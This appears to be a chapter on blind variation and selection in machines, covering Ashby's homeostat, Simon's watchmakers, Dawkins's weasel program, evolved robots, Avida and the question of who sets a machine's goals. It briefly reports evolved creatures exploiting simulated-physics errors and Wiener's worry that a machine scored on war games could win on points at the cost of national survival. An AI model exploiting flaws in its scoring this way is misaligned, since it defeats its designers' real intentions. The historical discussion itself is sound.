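Ashby's remedy was to drop his simplifying assumption that every variable acts immediately on every other. An animal at the opposite extreme would consist of many small, unconnected ultrastable systems. These would search independently, so the waiting time would be that in the third row of the table.

Ashby cites an experiment by the zoologist George Parker as evidence that separate learning can occur within one animal. Parker fed a sea anemone from one side of its mouth, alternating bits of meat with bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice. The anemone accepted both for eight or ten trials, then only the meat. When he moved to the other side, it accepted the paper again until that side had learned too.

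The experiment also shows a drawback of independence, since what one side had learned did not help the other. The drawback is greater when parts have to work together. In chewing, a tongue movement that is harmless while the teeth are parting is painful when they are closing. A tongue and a jaw that searched separately, each with its own test of success, would have no way to find the right combination. Ashby concluded that a fully connected system can represent a complex organism but takes almost unlimited time to adapt. Dividing the system completely lets it adapt quickly, but it can then no longer represent such an organism.

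Ashby therefore looked for a system whose parts could be connected at some times and independent at others. A learner driver who changes gear may accidentally steer towards the pavement, whereas an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering. The learner has to make some actions independent as well as coordinate others. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had observed that two reflexes in a dog with a severed spinal cord may not affect each other when both are weak, but may interfere when one or both are strong. Ashby modelled this with what he called part-functions, variables that stay constant for some of the time and vary for the rest. While a variable is constant, its neighbours cannot affect each other through it. The system divides into temporary subsystems, whose boundaries shift as different variables become active.

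Search time rises steeply with the size of these subsystems. Suppose the thousand variables, each with an even chance of success per second, are divided into independent blocks in which all the variables must succeed together. With blocks of ten, the whole system takes about an hour and a half on average. With blocks of twenty it takes about eight weeks, and with blocks of forty more than 100,000 years. Ashby (1947) arrived at a similar scale in *Volume 10 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noting that a system should have no more than six to ten part-functions active on average if it is to find a stable set soon.

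May drew an example of the same effect from Gardner and Ashby's simulations. A system of twelve variables with 15 per cent of the possible connections has almost no chance of being stable. If the same number of connections all lie within three separate blocks of four variables, the chance rises to 35 per cent. That is the chance that all three blocks are stable at once, so each block must be stable about 70 per cent of the time. A machine that could keep each block once it became stable would reach full stability even sooner.

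Battle's simulated robot also fits Ashby's account, since it settled sooner when it had fewer internal connections. By 1956 Ashby considered separation necessary rather than just helpful. In *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956), he recorded a proof, which he considered better than the one in his book, that a system can accumulate adaptations only if the parts that learn are separate.

Blocks that are stable on their own may become unstable when connected. Ashby gives an example of three variables that are stable individually and in pairs but unstable all together. In another example, making one variable more stable by itself makes the whole system unstable. A machine that perfects its parts one at a time can therefore lose all its progress when they begin to interact. Dividing the system into blocks works best if the variables that need to be coordinated already share a block and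 the links between blocks are weak or intermittent. Ashby's arithmetic shows how much time such a division would save, but not how blind variation could produce it.

### Two watchmakers

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon used a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to argue for the advantage of stable parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of a thousand parts each, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins these in tens to make larger units, and then joins ten of those into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the subassembly in his hands.

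Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds a thousand parts in a row without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he completes each with a probability of 0.99^10, or about nine in ten.

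Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora. He reasoned that Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly and loses about twenty times as much work at each interruption, while Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to finish. This exaggerates the difference because it does not fully count the work that goes into the assemblies Hora finishes. If one counts every attempt to add a part, Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to two thousand.

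Simon concluded that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. The parable supports this with respect to retention, but it contains no blind variation. Both watchmakers know the design of the watch and always pick up the right part, and the only random events are the telephone calls. If Hora had to find each subassembly by joining parts at random, its stability would help him keep it but not find it.

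Simon also assumes that a watch can be divided into groups of ten parts that hold together. A homeostat has no equivalent of finishing a tenth of the watch and setting it aside.

### Dawkins's phrase

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described a computer program that has to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible lines, or about 1.2 × 10^40. A program that typed a new random line a billion times a second would take about 4 × 10^23 years on average to produce the right one.

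Dawkins's program starts with a random line and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy closest to the target, however slight the resemblance, and repeats the process with that copy. The first run he reported reached the target in 43 generations, and two others took 64 and 41.

Ashby's three formulas explain most of the difference. With 28 characters and a 1/27 chance of getting each one right, getting them all right at once takes 27^28 attempts on average. Finding them one after another takes 28 × 27 = 756 attempts on average. If every wrong character changes at random in each round and the correct ones stay fixed, the search takes about 105 rounds on average. Dawkins's program produces many copies in each generation and does not lock correct letters. A copying error can therefore spoil a correct letter, but a copy with such an error usually loses to one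 without it.

The program shows that undirected errors can quickly reach a very improbable result if each round starts from the best attempt from the previous round. The errors are undirected because a letter is no more likely to change into the right one than into any particular wrong one. But the program chooses the best attempt by comparing each one with a target, and Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no such distant target.

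Even if we accept that the program is given its target, it also relies on a convenient kind of score. Every correct letter improves a line by the same amount, whatever the other letters are, so there is always a small step that helps. In a homeostat, by contrast, whether one connection has the right sign may depend on the sign of another. If the program gave credit only for complete words, the seven correct letters in "METHINKZ" would add nothing to a line's score. Selection could not then build the first word letter by letter, and a program that typed random eight-letter strings would need about 280 billion attempts on average to find it.

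## Evolving populations of programs and robots

Dawkins's program makes copies, which the homeostat cannot do. A system that copies a description of its wiring can change the copy and keep the original, so a harmful change affects only that copy.

Copying also deals with two of the homeostat's weaknesses, that it cannot partly succeed and that it has to survive all its errors. In a population, a thermostat that lets the bath's temperature swing by five degrees can displace one that lets it swing by ten, even if neither works well yet. A fatal error removes only one member, and copies of the others can replace it.

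Evolving a robot's wiring requires a description of the wiring that can be copied and something to copy it, and in most experiments a person supplies both. A badly wired robot stays badly wired, and the improvement appears only in its successors.

### One generation, step by step

Computer scientists call a procedure of this kind an evolutionary algorithm. It usually starts from a population of random variants and repeats these steps:

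1. Score each variant with the fitness function.
2. Copy the variants with high scores and discard those with low ones.
3. Mutate the copies by changing parts of them at random.
4. Recombine the copies by joining part of one to part of another.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new population.

*Evolutionary Computation* (Altenberg, 2016) lists several branches of the field, which differ in what they vary and how. Genetic algorithms rely heavily on recombination, while evolutionary programming traditionally varies small abstract machines by mutation alone.

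Suppose a vehicle on a straight track has a sensor that detects whether a lamp is far to the left, near on the left, near on the right, or far to the right. A string of four bits gives the vehicle's response to each situation in that order, with 0 for "drive left" and 1 for "drive right". The fitness function awards one point for each situation in which the vehicle drives towards the lamp, so the best string is 0011, with four points.

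| Stage | Strings, with scores in brackets |
|---|---|
| Starting population | 0001 (3), 0110 (2), 1101 (1), 1100 (0) |
| Copies of the best two | 0001 (3), 0110 (2) |
| Copies after mutation | 0001 (3), 0111 (3) |
| Copies after recombination | 0011 (4), 0101 (2) |
| New population | 0001 (3), 0110 (2), 0011 (4), 0101 (2) |

Each copied bit has a one in eight chance of flipping, whether or not it is correct, so the mutation is undirected. In this generation, only the last bit of 0110 flips. The program then cuts both copies in the middle and swaps their second halves. This recombination leaves the total number of correct bits in the two copies at six, but puts four of them in the same string. The new population consists of the two parents and the two altered copies, and the average score has risen from 1.5 to 2.75.

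With the original best string, 0001, the vehicle reaches the lamp only when the lamp is on its left. If the lamp is near on the right, the vehicle drives left until the lamp is far away, then right until the lamp is near, and repeats this without ever reaching it. The string 0011 meets the behavioural test because the vehicle approaches the lamp from either side and heads back if someone pushes it away.

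The example is too small to show that selection is faster than random guessing, which would find the right one of the sixteen strings in sixteen attempts on average. It does show how much an experimenter can build in. The experimenter chose the lamp as the goal, provided a sensor that distinguishes left from right, and wrote a fitness function that credits each correct response separately.

### Falling off a table

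The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a less deliberate kind of selection in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about small carts whose sensors drive their motors. His sixth vehicle comes from a group of vehicles driving about on a table. A variation of one of the survivors replaces each vehicle that falls off (summarised in Berends 2022). The variations can come from a builder who copies in a hurry and makes mistakes. He need not understand the wiring or know which mistakes were improvements.

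Braitenberg thought it easier to invent simple mechanisms that produce complex behaviour than to work out a mechanism from the behaviour. With his copying routine, the builder may not even know why the resulting vehicle stays on the table.

The wiring of such a vehicle can be very simple. Gallio Lab's *Braitenberg Vehicle Evolution* simulates a vehicle that evolves to avoid heat. It has a temperature sensor on each side, and the speeds of its left and right wheels are

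v_L = w_I h(s_L) + w_C h(s_R) + v₀

v_R = w_I h(s_R) + w_C h(s_L) + v₀

Here s_L and s_R are the readings of the left and right sensors, h converts a reading into a signal, w_I is the strength of the connection from each sensor to the wheel on its own side, w_C is the strength of the crossed connection, and v₀ is a basic speed. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

v_L − v_R = (w_I − w_C)(h(s_L) − h(s_R)).

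Suppose the signal grows with temperature and the left side is hotter. If w_I is greater than w_C, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle steers right, away from the heat. If w_C is greater, it steers into the heat. When both strengths are drawn at random from the same distribution, the odds of steering the correct way are even, as they were for Ashby's single-loop thermostat. Selection only has to remove the vehicles that steer the wrong way.

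Braitenberg's table also differs from the four-bit example because its test is pass or fail. A vehicle is either on the table or on the floor, and the survivors receive no score. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) calls such a threshold a minimal criterion and contrasts it with a fitness function to be maximised. Vehicles that stand still or drive in small circles also pass, like Battle's robots that satisfied their light sensors by spinning on the spot. To find out whether a survivor avoids edges, one would have to place it facing the edge at many points and see whether it turns.

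The behaviour that selection favours also depends on what happens at the edge of the world. Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, describes PolyWorld, Larry Yaeger's simulated world of evolving creatures, in which one species gathered along the edge. Once enough creatures lived there, they had a steady supply of mates and of carcasses to eat. The same habit would be dangerous on Braitenberg's table, where vehicles can fall off.

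### A learning machine that did worse than chance

One of the earliest attempts to let a computer find its own programs by random change failed. Richard Friedberg, then a medical student, ran the experiment on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1957 and published the first part of his results in 1958. He simulated a very simple computer whose programs were 64 instructions long. He gave it tasks such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and a "teacher" program checked the answers.

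Friedberg's learning procedure kept a record for each of the 64 locations and favoured whichever instruction had most often been in that location when the program succeeded. It did not copy successful programs. Friedberg reported limited success. Minsky (1961) wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the machine had learned some extremely simple tasks, but had taken about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

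One of the two things Minsky blamed was the assignment of credit. An instruction usually helps only in combination with others, so its record of successes in one location is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a program has two locations, each holding either X or Y, and works only if they match, as XX or YY. X and Y then each appear in the first location in half of the successes and half of the failures, so the tally is useless however long it runs. The two-unit homeostat had the same property, since neither sign was right for one connection until the other was set. Copying XX whole would have kept the combination.

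Useless credit assignment would explain a result no better than chance, but not one a thousand times worse. Minsky attributed the worse result to the small size of the machine's steps. The machine changed only one instruction at a time, so each program was almost identical to the one before and, if that one had failed, was likely to fail for the same reason. A machine that drew an entirely new program each time would at least have moved to a different part of the space of programs. Minsky called this problem the "mesa" phenomenon, because the landscape of scores is mostly flat, like a tableland, and a small step usually leaves the score unchanged.

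Even on one of the simplest tasks, the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success. If a larger task consists of two such tasks, and solving only one earns nothing, Ashby's multiplication implies that the search takes several hundred thousand times as long.

In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the procedure. They compared machines that graded individual instructions with machines that did not, and concluded that grading could help. Minsky disagreed. With the improvements, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine had become only a little worse than chance. He thought the changes had just made the search more random, and so more like the guessing that had beaten it. The two conclusions are not quite contradictory, since a machine can do better with grading than without and still do worse than guessing.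 But the machine would have had to beat guessing to show that its learning was useful.

Friedberg and colleagues did succeed by dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty. Minsky pointed out that this success did not use the grading mechanism. He concluded that a learning system cannot solve very hard problems unless it starts with advanced abilities or is given a graded series of problems, each solvable with what it has already learned. The only alternative he allowed was exploration on the fantastic scale of organic evolution.

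### Predicting a sequence

In *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966), Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh mutated whole machines and kept the ones that performed best. They regarded prediction as a prerequisite of intelligent behaviour, so they evolved the machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

These were finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, and a table gives the output and next state for each combination of state and input symbol. One state is enough to predict 010101…, because 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1. The machine needs a second state to predict 00110011…, because it must record whether the current symbol is the first or second of its pair.

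Three decades later, Fogel, Angeline and Fogel's *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines* returned to one of the 1966 tasks, predicting a sequence that repeated the twelve symbols 101110011101. Each population had a hundred machines with three to twenty-five states each, and each machine was scored by the fraction of symbols it predicted correctly. The program compared each machine with randomly chosen rivals, kept the half with the most wins, and gave each survivor one mutated offspring. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the starting state, change an output, or change which state came next. In the basic version, all five kinds were equally likely, and each offspring received three mutations on average. The machines started with ten symbols to predict and received another every five generations.

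The best machine's score, averaged over fifty runs, rose towards 100 per cent over 750 generations. In two other versions, each part of a machine had its own mutation rate, which could also mutate. These versions appeared to improve faster, though Fogel and colleagues warned that their statistics were not conclusive.

Three differences from Friedberg's machine plausibly explain the better result. The program copied whole machines, so instructions that worked together stayed together. A machine that predicted seven symbols in ten received more credit than one that predicted six, whereas a program for AND on Friedberg's machine either passed or failed. Changing one entry in a machine's table often left most of its predictions unchanged. Fogel and colleagues emphasised this last point, that an offspring should behave much like its parent while leaving room for variety.

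However, good prediction is not goal-directed behaviour in the minimal sense. The machine's predictions do not affect the sequence, so the machine brings nothing to an end state and corrects no disturbance. The 1966 book treated prediction as half of intelligent behaviour, and the other half as turning the prediction into a suitable response in light of some objective. Here the experimenters supplied the objective by deciding how to score each right or wrong prediction.

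### Ants, swimmers and a robot that recharged

When the evolving machines move about, selection can act on behaviour that is closer to goal-seeking. In David Jefferson and colleagues' *The Genesys System*, from the early 1990s, simulated ants had to follow a trail of black squares on a white grid, with turns, gaps and jumps that became harder along the way. Each ant was controlled by either a finite-state machine or a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A typical population had about 65,000 ants.

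The first ants had random programs. They could sense and move, but had no built-in ability to follow trails. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population was nearly perfect at following the trail. Jefferson and colleagues provided the senses, the movements and the task, while selection shaped how the ants moved in response to what they sensed. But a high score on one trail can come from a general habit of looking for the next black square or from a routine that happens to suit that trail's gaps. Only the general habit would be goal-directed, and testing the ants on a different trail would show which they had.

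In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims included a check of this kind in the score. He evolved the bodies of simulated creatures along with their controllers. Each creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints, and its description specified the size of the blocks, how they were attached, and a network linking sensors to the forces at the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. About a fifth survived each round, and mutation and two kinds of recombination produced their offspring. A hundred generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

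Sims selected creatures for swimming, walking, jumping and following a light. A creature that swims fast in whatever direction it faces does not pass the behavioural test, because speed alone is not an end state. To evolve followers, Sims gave the creatures light sensors, ran several trials with the light in different places, and averaged their speed towards it, so a creature could not do well by always swimming the same way. The best followers steered towards the light wherever it was, which is goal-directed behaviour in the minimal sense.

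Sims built in the physics, the repertoire of parts, the light sensors and the reward for approaching the light. He did not specify how many blocks a creature should have or how it should steer. He also had to prevent tall creatures from gaining speed on land by falling over, so he let each creature collapse and settle before measuring its speed. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any error in the simulated physics that gave them free energy.

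Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada avoided this last problem by using a real robot, a wheeled cylinder called a Khepera, about 5.5 centimetres across. It moved around a small walled arena, where a black patch of floor in one corner, with a lamp above it, served as a charging area. The robot's simulated battery lasted for fifty movements and refilled at once when the robot drove onto the patch. The robot had a sensor for its battery level, and a neural network with about a hundred connection strengths controlled its wheels.

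*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) describes a fitness function that rewarded the robot at each step for turning its wheels fast and keeping away from walls. The function had no term for the battery, the lamp or the charging area. But points accumulated over a lifetime, and recharging could extend a lifetime from fifty movements to a maximum of 150. Each generation's hundred controllers took turns in the same robot, and the 240 generations took ten days of continuous running, an average of 36 seconds per lifetime.

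The best controllers drove fast around the arena, turned towards the charging area when the battery was nearly empty, and left once it was full. The return to the charging area meets the behavioural test because the robot reached the same small area from different places. It is also more complex than following a light, because the robot had to respond differently to the same lamp depending on its battery level. The experimenters had supplied almost everything that made returning worthwhile, including the battery sensor and a lamp that always marked the charging corner, but not the rule "go to the lamp when the battery is low".

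*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a 2010 review of this line of work by Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller, includes an earlier experiment with robots in a looping maze. In fewer than a hundred generations, the robots evolved to drive through it without hitting the walls. The Khepera is round and can drive equally well in either direction, but it has more sensors on one side. The evolved robots drove with that side in front. No one had to specify this direction, presumably because robots that drove the other way hit walls more often and left fewer copies.

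### Programs that copy themselves

In all these experiments, a separate program copied the controllers, but in Avida, a software platform for studying evolution, the programs copy themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random copying errors could produce an ability that depends on many instructions working together.

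Each Avida program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had fifty instructions, of which fifteen copied the program and thirty-five did nothing. When a program copied an instruction, it had a 0.25 per cent chance of writing a different one, with all the others equally likely. Each new copy also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. The world held 3,600 programs, and each new program overwrote an existing one. A faster program could make more copies before another overwrote it.

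The experimenters gave programs extra speed for performing any of nine logic operations on strings of 32 bits, provided all 32 bits of the result were right. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so that 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction was *nand*, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. EQU requires at least five *nand* instructions, coordinated with instructions that move data around. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The rewards also multiplied each other, so a program that could do all nine had its speed multiplied by 2^25, or about 34 million.

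EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers had a record of every ancestor, so they could trace how EQU evolved. In the population they studied most closely, it appeared after 111 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the program's ability to perform EQU. A single mutation had completed the mechanism, but nearly all the other parts were already there, and 22 of the 35 were also needed for simpler operations.

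Of the 111 steps leading to EQU, 45 raised the program's fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The mutation immediately before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half because it disabled one of the simpler operations. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so the next mutation needed the harmful one to work in that program. The harmful mutation survived long enough because a program with a poor score could still leave a few offspring. A rule that copied only the best program would have prevented this.

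Lenski and colleagues then took the intermediate rewards away. In fifty populations rewarded only for EQU, it never evolved, even though they tested about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million when all nine operations earned rewards. Both numbers are tiny beside the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of fifty instructions. One would expect the same failure with Dawkins's phrase if the program gave credit only for complete words. The need for intermediate rewards is also close to Minsky's demand for a graded series of problems.

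No particular simpler operation had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, as long as several were. In another set of runs, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler operations, testing all 36 possible choices with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every choice and in 124 of the 360 populations overall, or 34 per cent. The rate was 46 per cent with all the rewards, but the difference could be due to chance.

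One objection is that the experimenters biased the result by choosing an ability that could be built from simpler, useful ones. Lenski and colleagues replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair defence of the theory, but for a claim about machines it also points to a large contribution from the designers, who decided which operations earned rewards and made the harder ones worth more. However, they did not design the programs and could not have predicted the routes to EQU. It first appeared after between 51 and 721 steps, depending on the population, and through substitutions, insertions and even deletions.

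EQU does not meet the test for goal-directed behaviour because the program, though it gives the right answer for any two strings, has no end state to restore after a disturbance. The experiment is still evidence that undirected errors can build a mechanism with dozens of interdependent parts, which the second version of the claim requires.

Laura Grabowski and colleagues used Avida to evolve something closer to a goal-seeker in *On the Evolution of Motility and Intelligent Tactic Response* (2008). They gave the programs instructions for moving, turning and sensing the local level of a simulated substance, and rewarded movement towards higher levels. A single reading cannot show in which direction the level rises, so a program has to store one reading, move, take another and compare the two. Programs evolved that did this, continuing when the level had risen and turning when it had not, much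 as some bacteria find food. Because such a program responds to the change in level rather than to its position on the grid, it can climb from many starting points and resume if something moves it. The experimenters provided the sensor, the memory and the reward, and selection combined them into a loop that corrects its own errors.

### Blind changes to very large networks

These evolved controllers were small. Floreano and Mondada's robot had about a hundred connection strengths, and many researchers long doubted that random changes could improve networks with billions of them. Qiu, Gan, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that such changes could. In each round, they made about thirty variants of a trained language model by adding random noise to all its connection strengths, and scored the variants on a task. They then changed the model by a weighted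 average of the noise, giving more weight to the better variants. On an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, this did better than standard methods of training by reward.

The noise is undirected, since each connection is as likely to change for the better as for the worse. But the models had already been trained by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each connection to reduce the error. The experiment therefore supports the first version of the claim, that selection can tune a mechanism that already works, on a far larger machine than any of the earlier experiments used. It does not show that the same noise could have produced a competent language model from random connections.

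## Who or what sets the goal

In nearly all of these experiments, people decided what counted as success. Jefferson and colleagues gave their ants points for following a trail, Sims gave his creatures points for approaching a light, and Ashby set the limits on his magnets. A sceptic can therefore accept every result and still hold that the goals belonged to the experimenters and that selection only found ways to reach them.

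Ashby took up a broader form of this doubt in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* An old argument for the existence of God rests on the assumption that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, he replied that a machine can show more design than that if it can use information from its own experience. Its real designer is then its builder together with the environment that supplied the information.

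### The chess player

In March 1952, at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics in New York, Ashby asked whether the machine could outplay its designer. By this he meant more than winning, since a machine can beat a mediocre player just by calculating further ahead. If the designer could see three moves ahead, Ashby wanted the machine limited to three as well, so that it could win only by judging positions better.

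Suppose the designer writes his own judgement into the machine as rules, one of which forbids giving up the queen for a lesser piece. The rule excludes many bad moves, but also the occasional winning sacrifice, which the designer cannot exempt because he cannot recognise it. Ashby concluded that the candidates must come from a source independent of the designer's opinions, and he proposed a random one. Most of what it produces will be worse than the designer's play, so the machine has to keep the patterns of play that lead to wins and break up those that lead to losses.

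Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor, objected that a random source adds no information. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that a systematic search through the possibilities would do as well.

Bigelow was right that random noise contains no information about chess, since it is just as likely to produce a given move in a position where that move loses as in one where it wins. But Ashby's machine also receives the results of its games. These depend on how well it played, so they provide information about chess.

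The amount is small, since a game that can only be won or lost yields at most one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If the machine wins one game in a hundred, each result yields about 0.08 bits on average. Picking out one of the homeostat's 390,625 wirings takes 18.6 bits, so a machine would need at least nineteen pass-or-fail results to find a particular wiring, and usually far more. Ashby made the related point in 1956 that if one person picks an object by following another's calls of "reject" and "accept", the search is fastest when the two calls are equally likely, because each call then halves the remaining possibilities.

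Alan Turing had already discussed Wiesner's alternative in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). His example was a search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting upwards from 51 or by guessing at random. Turing noted that guessing may repeat a number but requires no record of past attempts, while counting may start with a huge block that contains no solutions. He thought the random method was probably better for a learning machine, because many forms of behaviour would satisfy its teacher.

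In his own example, counting works better than random guessing. The only answer is 81, which counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st attempt and counting down from 199 reaches on the 119th. Random guessing with repeats takes 149 attempts on average. When a single solution could be anywhere, a search that never repeats a guess needs, on average, about half as many attempts as random guessing with repeats.

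So Wiesner was right too, but his objection only slightly weakens Ashby's claim. The homeostat's switches already step through their positions in a fixed order, and the variation is still undirected. Ashby's argument requires a supply of candidates that includes those the designer would have ruled out, and a systematic list can include them just as a random one can.

Neither method can search chess exhaustively, although Ashby's estimate of the difficulty was far too high. In 1956 he imagined ten men on each side, each with about six possible moves, and asked how long a machine would take to find the best next two moves for White, allowing for two replies by Black. His answer was nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second, but he had treated all ten men as moving at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, which gives about sixty options per turn and 13 million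 sequences of four turns, so the same machine would take 13 seconds. But a game of forty moves a side would have about 10^142 sequences, so the machine still needs to evaluate positions that it cannot analyse to the end.

### Who says what winning is

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. The programs scored positions by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces lost or gained. They adjusted the weights based on past games until, by the end of the 1950s, they could defeat the person who had programmed them. People who played against them found them original in their tactics and even in how they weighted the factors.

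The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, published a refutation the same year. He denied that the machine had a will and insisted that it produced nothing that had not been put into it. He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were either the programmer's or followed from them by rules the programmer had also written.

Wiener and Samuel were talking about different things. Wiener was right that Samuel had not put the winning weights into the program, since a man who could have worked them out would have played better himself. But Samuel did supply the goal. In his 1959 account of the program, he said that such learning needs a definite goal, in this case winning the game, and at least one intermediate measure that the designer knows to be good or bad. In checkers he used the number of pieces on each side. If he had reversed both the definition of winning and the sign of this measure,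 the program would have learned by the same procedure to lose its pieces as fast as possible.

Later chess programs provided more decisive evidence on Ashby's question. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, started from random play and learned by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In a thousand-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it did not win by the kind of brute calculation that Ashby wanted to exclude. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, including what counts as checkmate. Its learning was directed, because it calculated how to change its connections after each batch of games. It therefore supports Ashby's claim about the results of games but not his claim about random candidates.

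Wiener worried that the people who supply a machine's purpose might supply the wrong one. If military planners trained a machine on war games whose scoring did not match what their country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In a milder example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy.

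### Selection in two stages

Ashby returned to the designer's share in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He began by arguing that ideas are easy to generate and that solving a problem is therefore a matter of selection. An equation of thirteen symbols, each drawn from fifty possibilities, can be written as 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule stands for one digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child could also produce it, but would just as readily write down a false one. After learning some mathematics, the child rejects more equations rather than producing more.

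A critic might reply that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who says that no machine can put out more work than a man puts in. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running without violating conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. A designer could likewise use a small selection to set off a larger one, as a gardener does by choosing a sieve that then selects the stones.

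Ashby measured the gain in bits. In his example, he knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory. Since 50,000 is about 2^15.6, Ashby's one-bit selection has led to a selection of about 15.6 bits.

In the example, the secretary can find the number only because somebody has already compiled a directory that pairs names with numbers. The extra bits come from the directory, just as the factory's energy comes from the coal. Ashby accepted the general point, writing in his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?* that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. An amplifier of selection thus extends the designer's small contribution by drawing on information from elsewhere.

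The example also shows that the part of the task that grows is finding the number. The secretary does nearly all of that work, but Ashby alone decides that the number should be Green's.

Ashby's plan for a problem-solving machine divides the work in the same way. The designer connects the part of the world he wants to change, X, to a selecting device, S, built to come to rest only when X meets certain conditions. S sends disturbances into X whenever X fails to meet them. The whole system can rest only when both parts do, so X can settle only in a state that meets the conditions. To answer the objection that the variation still comes from the designer, Ashby connected S to an independent source of noise, such as a noisy vacuum tube, and let S open and close the channel.

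In the homeostat, the conditions are that all four magnets stay at the centre. Ashby hoped that a larger machine could find a form of social organisation that would be stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The designer need not know what such an organisation looks like, but must name the three conditions. The machine will accept anything that meets them, which might include a country that had lost nine-tenths of its population.

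### The experimenter's place in the scheme

Turing had drawn the comparison with evolution more explicitly than Ashby. In the 1950 paper he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, then trying another if the first learned badly. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

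Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than nature for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent judge can measure them sooner. The experimenter is also not restricted to random mutations, since he can often find the cause of a weakness and think of a change that would correct it. This second advantage gives up undirected variation, because diagnosing and correcting faults is ordinary engineering, even when it involves many prototypes.

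Turing did not pursue one consequence of his comparison. Evolution has no experimenter, yet organisms come to seek food and avoid danger. If a machine can also do without an experimenter to judge its behaviour, its goal must come from somewhere else.

### Every machine selects

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that selection needs no judge. Systems generally move to equilibrium, and most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so the system goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. It rejects the states it leaves and retains those it stays in. Ashby disputed the common saying that a machine cannot select, writing that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". A machine with 1,024 states that always ends in one of four has made a selection of eight bits, whether or not anybody wanted those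 four.

One of his examples is a computer whose stores are full of the digits 0 to 9. The machine repeatedly takes two of them, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. The product is odd only if both digits are odd, so the even digits spread at the expense of the odd ones. A zero never changes into anything else, and any digit multiplied by it becomes zero, so zeros eventually fill the stores.

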